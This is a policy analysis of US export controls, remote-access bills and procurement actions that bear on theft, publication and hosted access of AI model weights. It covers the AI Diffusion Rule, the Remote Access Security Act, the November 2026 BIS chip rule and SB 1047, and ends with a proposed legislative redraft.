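Separate duties can leave gaps between the people responsible for them. An agency that deals with software packages may learn of stolen cloud keys weeks before anyone at an AI company realises that one of the keys opens the company's storage. Sharing incident reports would help, and agencies could do so without enforcing the same rule.

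An account that treated the four threats together would have changed its advice within weeks in the summer of 2026. In July, K3 did poorly at building attacks, which suggested that stealing a leading American model would still add a lot to a hacker's abilities. At the end of August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was much better at this by the company's own figures. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes that a user can remove that model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. From then on, preventing theft did less to keep this ability from attackers, and patching became more urgent. American developers still had reason to keep their security strong, because the same servers may also have held newer models that no open model could match.

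## Laws that join the threats and laws that keep them apart

Five parts of a legal text largely determine how it affects the four threats:

- the act it regulates, such as sending a file abroad
- the object, such as the weights of models above a certain size
- the person it binds
- the exemptions
- the remedy, such as a licence, a fine or a ban

If these parts don't fit together, the law may cover harmless conduct, miss the harmful act, bind someone who cannot comply, or make matters worse. The June 2026 order against Anthropic failed on the first part. Its wording left unclear whether using a model remotely counted as sending it abroad, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

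### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created the first American export control on weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the control, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Among other reasons, reprinted in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the government feared that such models would help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction.

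Sending these weights to any other country required a licence. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient's headquarters or parent company was outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany. Companies from those places could store the weights in most countries without an individual licence if the building and network met strict security conditions. Their regular foreign employees could also work with the weights, which the June 2026 order did not allow at first.

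The rule treated publication and hosted access separately. Akin Gump's *BIS New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that the rule did not control weights freely available to the public. BIS-approved data centres abroad could give customers API access to models. The rule would forbid this only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computers inside the United States.

One of the security conditions resembled the upload limits Redwood Research proposed. The operator had to limit how much data could leave through each connection to the weights. Any connection that could send out the whole file within six months had to be a narrow, well-defined API. For a file the size of Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, this rule covered any connection that could send out more than about 8.5 gigabytes a day.

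The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations was meant to rise as open models improved. The entry did not cover a model trained with fewer calculations than were needed to match the best published model on a range of common tests. If a developer published a model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ calculations to match, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence, but one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ still would.

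This builds counterfactual impact into the law. But the rule compared models by the amount of calculation used to train them, which is only a rough guide to ability. A developer with unusually efficient methods could train the world's best model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and export it freely. Comparing models by their average score across many tests causes another problem. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was close to the best American models in general ability but far behind in hacking. A closed model that only equalled K3 on average could have escaped control even if it was much better at building cyberattacks.

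The rule also restricted some harmless conduct. A Polish bank that wanted a private copy of a closed model would normally have been refused, because Poland was not on the list of partners. The harm was limited, since the bank could still have used the model through an API, or an American company could have hosted it in Warsaw. The rule had a larger gap in its protection against theft. A developer that kept its weights and chips in the United States needed no export licence and so did not have to meet the security conditions, even though spies might well try to steal the weights there.

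*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the control largely symbolic because of its exemptions. A developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights, but few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid applying for a licence. The exemption for published weights was a decision not to restrict publication, and the control still applied to private transfers.

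### Eighteen months in limbo

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to replace it. The department called the Biden administration's policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) that the rule was still legally in effect despite that announcement. The EAR therefore still had an entry for weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that June, though Commerce was not enforcing it and Lutnick relied on other provisions. GAO also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

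Some chip exporters were unsure whether a licence requirement from November 2023 still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had restated parts of the earlier policy. The requirement covered foreign subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in China and other embargoed countries. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS had sent the White House a final rule to remove parts of the Diffusion Rule in February but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reports.

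BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, on 19 November 2026. Protests from industry and allied governments give some support to this decision, but they were mainly about the limits on chips, which BIS could have dropped while keeping the entry for weights. The Biden administration had made the control on weights depend on a much less popular policy by putting both into one rule.

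### Two versions of the Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the use of controlled items through a network. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they cannot legally buy. IAPS cites reports that such rentals could increase China's access to AI computing power by about 60% in 2026.

The House passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The House text is in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the much narrower Senate text is in the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

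| Clause | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| User | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Connection | Any network, including the internet | Rented computing infrastructure |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and away from the item |
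| Danger | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk", for example by training a model that helps people make biological weapons |
| Provider's state of mind | Negligence is enough | Not specified |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

Neither version would ban anything immediately, because BIS would first have to decide which items and users need a licence. Both versions would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about planned rules, and the Senate version would also require a public report on matters such as privacy and the cost of compliance.

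The House definition is broader than one of the bill's cosponsors said it was. Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill covered "foreign persons of concern" from four countries. That limit is in the Senate text, but the House text covers any foreign person. It could apply to a French engineer in San Francisco who uses a server in Virginia. Latham & Watkins note that American jurisdiction extends to nearly all items in the United States and all American-made items abroad, so most ordinary software would be within its scope too.

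The House text does not distinguish between renting chips and using a model through an API, although the two raise different problems. Someone who rents chips chooses the programs that run on them and can train a new model, while an API customer can only send requests to a model that the provider has chosen and can monitor. IAPS concludes that the text appears to cover software used over the internet, which would give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models.

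The Senate text covers rented infrastructure, where the customer gets more or less bare machines. It leaves out managed platforms, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies the data and training instructions. A Chinese company barred from renting bare servers could therefore train the same model on a managed platform. IAPS recommends closing this gap.

The Senate text does not cover ordinary API use, because an API is not rented infrastructure and the control list has had no entry for model weights since November. The chips that process API requests are still on the list, but the customer does not rent them.

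The House text gives BIS a broad power over hosted models. The Commerce Secretary must find a serious risk before using it, but a future secretary could still require licences for all foreign users of a model, even though the provider cannot reliably tell who they are. Supporters can argue that BIS needs a broad power it can use selectively, because technology changes faster than Congress passes laws. IAPS adds that a law covering hosted software could spell out what BIS may and may not control, and make BIS less likely to rely on powers that do not fit AI models. That is a good reason to legislate on hosted models, but the House text does not spell out those limits.

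The Senate text also has a weakness, because the words "has demonstrated" may require BIS to wait for evidence of harm before it can act against a new danger. This is a high standard for chips that someone could use to train a dangerous model in a few months.

On 30 July 2026 the bill was still waiting for a vote in the Senate, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The firm thought the bill had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

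### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS created a control on remote computing, section 744.24 of the EAR, without waiting for Congress. The same rule removed ECCN 4E091. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work, and that it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip controls.

BIS is still regulating the movement of chips, so it did not need a new law. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The same applies to anyone who later resells the chips or changes their use.

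"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100, which many companies used to train models in 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. Data centres that share work through a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by renting out 500 chips at each of ten connected sites.

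The five parts of this rule fit together better than those of the House bill. The rule covers a specific kind of chip, and its threshold excludes small customers. A data centre that rents 760 advanced chips to one company can find out who owns that company, but a chatbot provider cannot do this for millions of users. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes BIS's demand for "robust due diligence", including checks on indirect ownership.

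The table applies the three texts to invented cases. "Possible" means BIS could require a licence but would first have to write a rule.

| Case | House bill | Senate bill | November rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Japan as bare servers | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| It trains a model on the same chips through a managed platform | Possible | No | Probably yes |
| It rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia | Possible | Possible | Probably no |
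| A programmer in Shanghai asks a hosted model for help | Possible | No | Probably no |
| A French engineer in San Francisco does the same | Possible | No | No |

The Virginia case is the rule's main gap, because an export control does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. Congress may still need to act. The Shanghai case is uncertain only for very heavy users. If a Chinese company sent enough requests to keep 1,000 chips busy, BIS might treat the provider as supplying computing power.

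Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) finds that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. Some object that BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, and that data centres already serving Chinese companies have only 90 days to get a licence. BIS can reply that advance notice would have given companies time to sign new contracts before the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

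### Broad bans, broad powers and an impossible duty

Four older texts show what happens when lawmakers choose the wrong act or object. They are two failed bills in Congress, a vetoed California bill, and an international agreement.

| Text | Act | Object | Person bound | Exemptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill (2025) | Import, export, joint research, investment | AI from China or going to China | Anyone in US jurisdiction | None for published weights | A ban, with prison for some violations |
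| ENFORCE Act (2024) | Export, and related work by Americans | AI systems with dangerous abilities | Exporters and other Americans | None for published weights | Licences, if BIS required them |
| SB 1047 (2024), final version | Training a model or making it available | Models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | The developer | Smaller models; very large modifications by others | Lawsuits by the state |
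| Wassenaar control (2013) | Export | Tools and technology for "intrusion software" | Exporters in member countries | Public material and basic research | National licences |

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's app became popular. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China and exports of American AI to China. It would have applied the penalties of export law, which allow up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Critics warned that a person who downloaded DeepSeek's weights might count as an importer.

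Hawley argued that money and data sent to Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States. The argument makes some sense for the DeepSeek app and for investment in Chinese companies, but not for someone who runs model weights downloaded for free at home. The bill therefore covered harmless conduct, and it could have made security worse by stopping tests like CrowdStrike's, which used DeepSeek's raw weights.

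The ENFORCE Act was meant to give BIS clear power to control exports of AI systems. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in May 2024 with members of both parties. The bill covered systems that could, for example, make it much easier to build biological weapons, as well as systems that someone could foreseeably modify to do so. Including modifiable systems is a sensible way to cover dangerous open-weight models, since users can remove their safeguards. But the bill applied the same definition to private and published weights and left BIS to decide how to treat each.

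Supporters thought existing law made it too hard to restrict open models, and the bill would not have required BIS to restrict any. But eight months later, BIS controlled closed weights under the powers it already had, so the bill would probably have mainly added power over publication and over Americans' work with foreigners. Congress should debate that power openly and set limits on it, especially because restrictions on publication raise free-speech questions.

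California's SB 1047 required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Early versions could be read to cover copies on other people's computers. Developers who published their models could not have complied, because they have no way to shut down copies that others have downloaded. After protests from the open-source community, Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill so that the requirement covered only training and models under the developer's control.

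The amendment corrected one error, but it also let a developer comply with the shutdown duty by turning off its own servers while every downloaded copy kept running. Wiener's defenders can fairly answer that the bill also required the developer to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm before making it available, which is the right time to act on weights that will be published. The bill separately required security against theft. The final text therefore kept the threats apart better than its reputation suggests, although the shutdown duty still added almost nothing for published models.

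Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Size is a poor guide to some harms. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* notes that people create sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models that have far fewer than 10 billion weights. But the bill was aimed at much larger disasters, so faulting it for missing these images is a little unfair. Its successor, SB 53, has no shutdown duty.

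### Calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk

American procurement law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage or subvert its products to spy on a military system or disrupt it. This power is reasonable against a company that a hostile government controls.

In early 2026 the Pentagon used the supply-chain risk label in a contract dispute with Anthropic, which would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and in late February he announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the formal notice in March covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

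The object was a model the Pentagon had been using, and the people bound were mainly contractors. The act is much harder to identify, because Anthropic had openly refused certain terms and no one had shown that an adversary had tampered with its software. A remedy for sabotage does not fit an open refusal, since the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought a different model.

The Pentagon's best reply is that a supplier that disapproves of a military operation might disable its model or change its behavior partway through. Dependence on a hosted model carries that risk, as the sudden loss of Fable 5 showed later in the year, though the government caused that shutdown. The military could reduce the risk by keeping a second model ready and requiring notice of changes. A label meant for hostile sabotage doesn't help contractors judge whether the code is safe, and it may discourage other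 developers from setting any limits on military use.

The courts initially disagreed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

### Federal proposals of late 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress that would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models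 take unintended actions that harm others.

These features alone do not separate theft, publication and hosted access. Approval before release matters much more for published weights than for a hosted model, because the regulator cannot reverse a mistaken decision to allow publication. The approval rules should therefore treat publication and hosting as different decisions and, before any publication, require tests of the model after malicious retraining.

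An approval rule also does nothing about theft. Evaluators inside a company could help with that if they check the security of the weights, but their presence would also give more people access to sensitive systems. Liability for a model's unintended actions is easiest to apply to a hosted model, because the developer can monitor and correct it. For a published model, the law would need to specify when other people's modifications end the developer's responsibility. SB 1047 tried to do this with a threshold based on the size of the modification.

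A well-staffed regulator with flexible powers may be able to work out these differences within a single approval process, as supporters of that approach can argue. The White House's voluntary review of new models is less encouraging. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the government completed its procedures in August 2026 without publishing them, and they apparently leave out open-weight models. Leaving those models out separates publication from hosted access, but it removes the review where a mistake would be permanent. The administration may have wanted to encourage American open models, and outsiders can test published weights without the government's help, but only after the weights are available to everyone.

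### The precedent of intrusion software

Export officials have already had to fix a control that failed to distinguish attackers from defenders. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries, including the United States, on which military and sensitive civilian goods to control. In December 2013 its members agreed to control tools for "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's defences to take data or run an attacker's instructions. They were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

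The members tried to protect ordinary users by leaving the intrusion software itself uncontrolled and controlling the tools for creating, delivering and operating it, and the technology for developing it. But a researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that the flaw is real and explains to the software's maker how it works. If the maker is abroad, that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and the researcher might need a licence to warn the maker.

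BIS proposed its American version in May 2015, and security companies objected strongly. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That autumn, because of the legal complexity, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers would have demonstrated flaws so that manufacturers could fix them. BIS did not adopt its proposal and returned to negotiations with the other members.

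In 2017 the members excluded information shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the control on tools to focus on software for commanding and controlling an intrusion. The United States put its version into effect in March 2022, with a further exception for most legitimate security work.

Spyware companies were a real danger, as the control's defenders said, and the original text exempted basic research and public material. But those exemptions did not cover private warnings about unrepaired flaws, which stay private because publishing them would help attackers. The control was fixed by explicitly excluding such warnings, but the American rule came more than eight years after the original agreement. Lawmakers who want to restrict AI models with hacking abilities could avoid much of that delay by exempting vulnerability research from the start.

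### Redrafting the House definition

The House text of the Remote Access Security Act would be much better with a narrower definition of remote access. IAPS offers one for the Senate bill, and its definition adds managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The first three verbs close the gap for managed platforms, but "operate" is risky because a court might decide that sending questions to a chatbot counts as operating a model.

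A redraft could read:

> "Remote access" means that a foreign person of concern, while outside the United States, uses listed computing chips over a network to train or alter an AI model, or to run other programs of its choice. It does not include sending requests to a model that the provider runs and whose weights the provider keeps. A provider needs a licence only if the customer's use exceeds a published amount of computing power and the provider knows, or would know after reasonable checks, who controls the customer.

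The regulated act is now renting computing power, and the regulated item is a listed chip. "Foreign person of concern" would have the Senate's definition, which includes subsidiaries of companies from the four countries. The provider must check only large customers, which is realistic. BIS could set the threshold for a large customer at the 12 million units in its November rule.

Under this wording, the provider that rents 5,000 chips to the Chinese company needs a licence, whether the chips are in Japan or Virginia and whether the company uses bare servers or a managed platform. The French engineer and the programmer in Shanghai can keep asking questions. The wording also covers a Chinese company that trains a hosted model further on its own data, if it uses enough computing power, because further training alters the model.

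Under the redraft, a Chinese military contractor could still ask a hosted model for help with a cyberattack, as defenders of the House text would point out. To prevent this, a separate clause should require providers to block specified kinds of dangerous answers for every customer, with an exemption for vetted security work. The redraft also does not stop distillers, who send requests rather than rent chips. H.R. 8283 addresses them more directly, although its own definition needs fixing.
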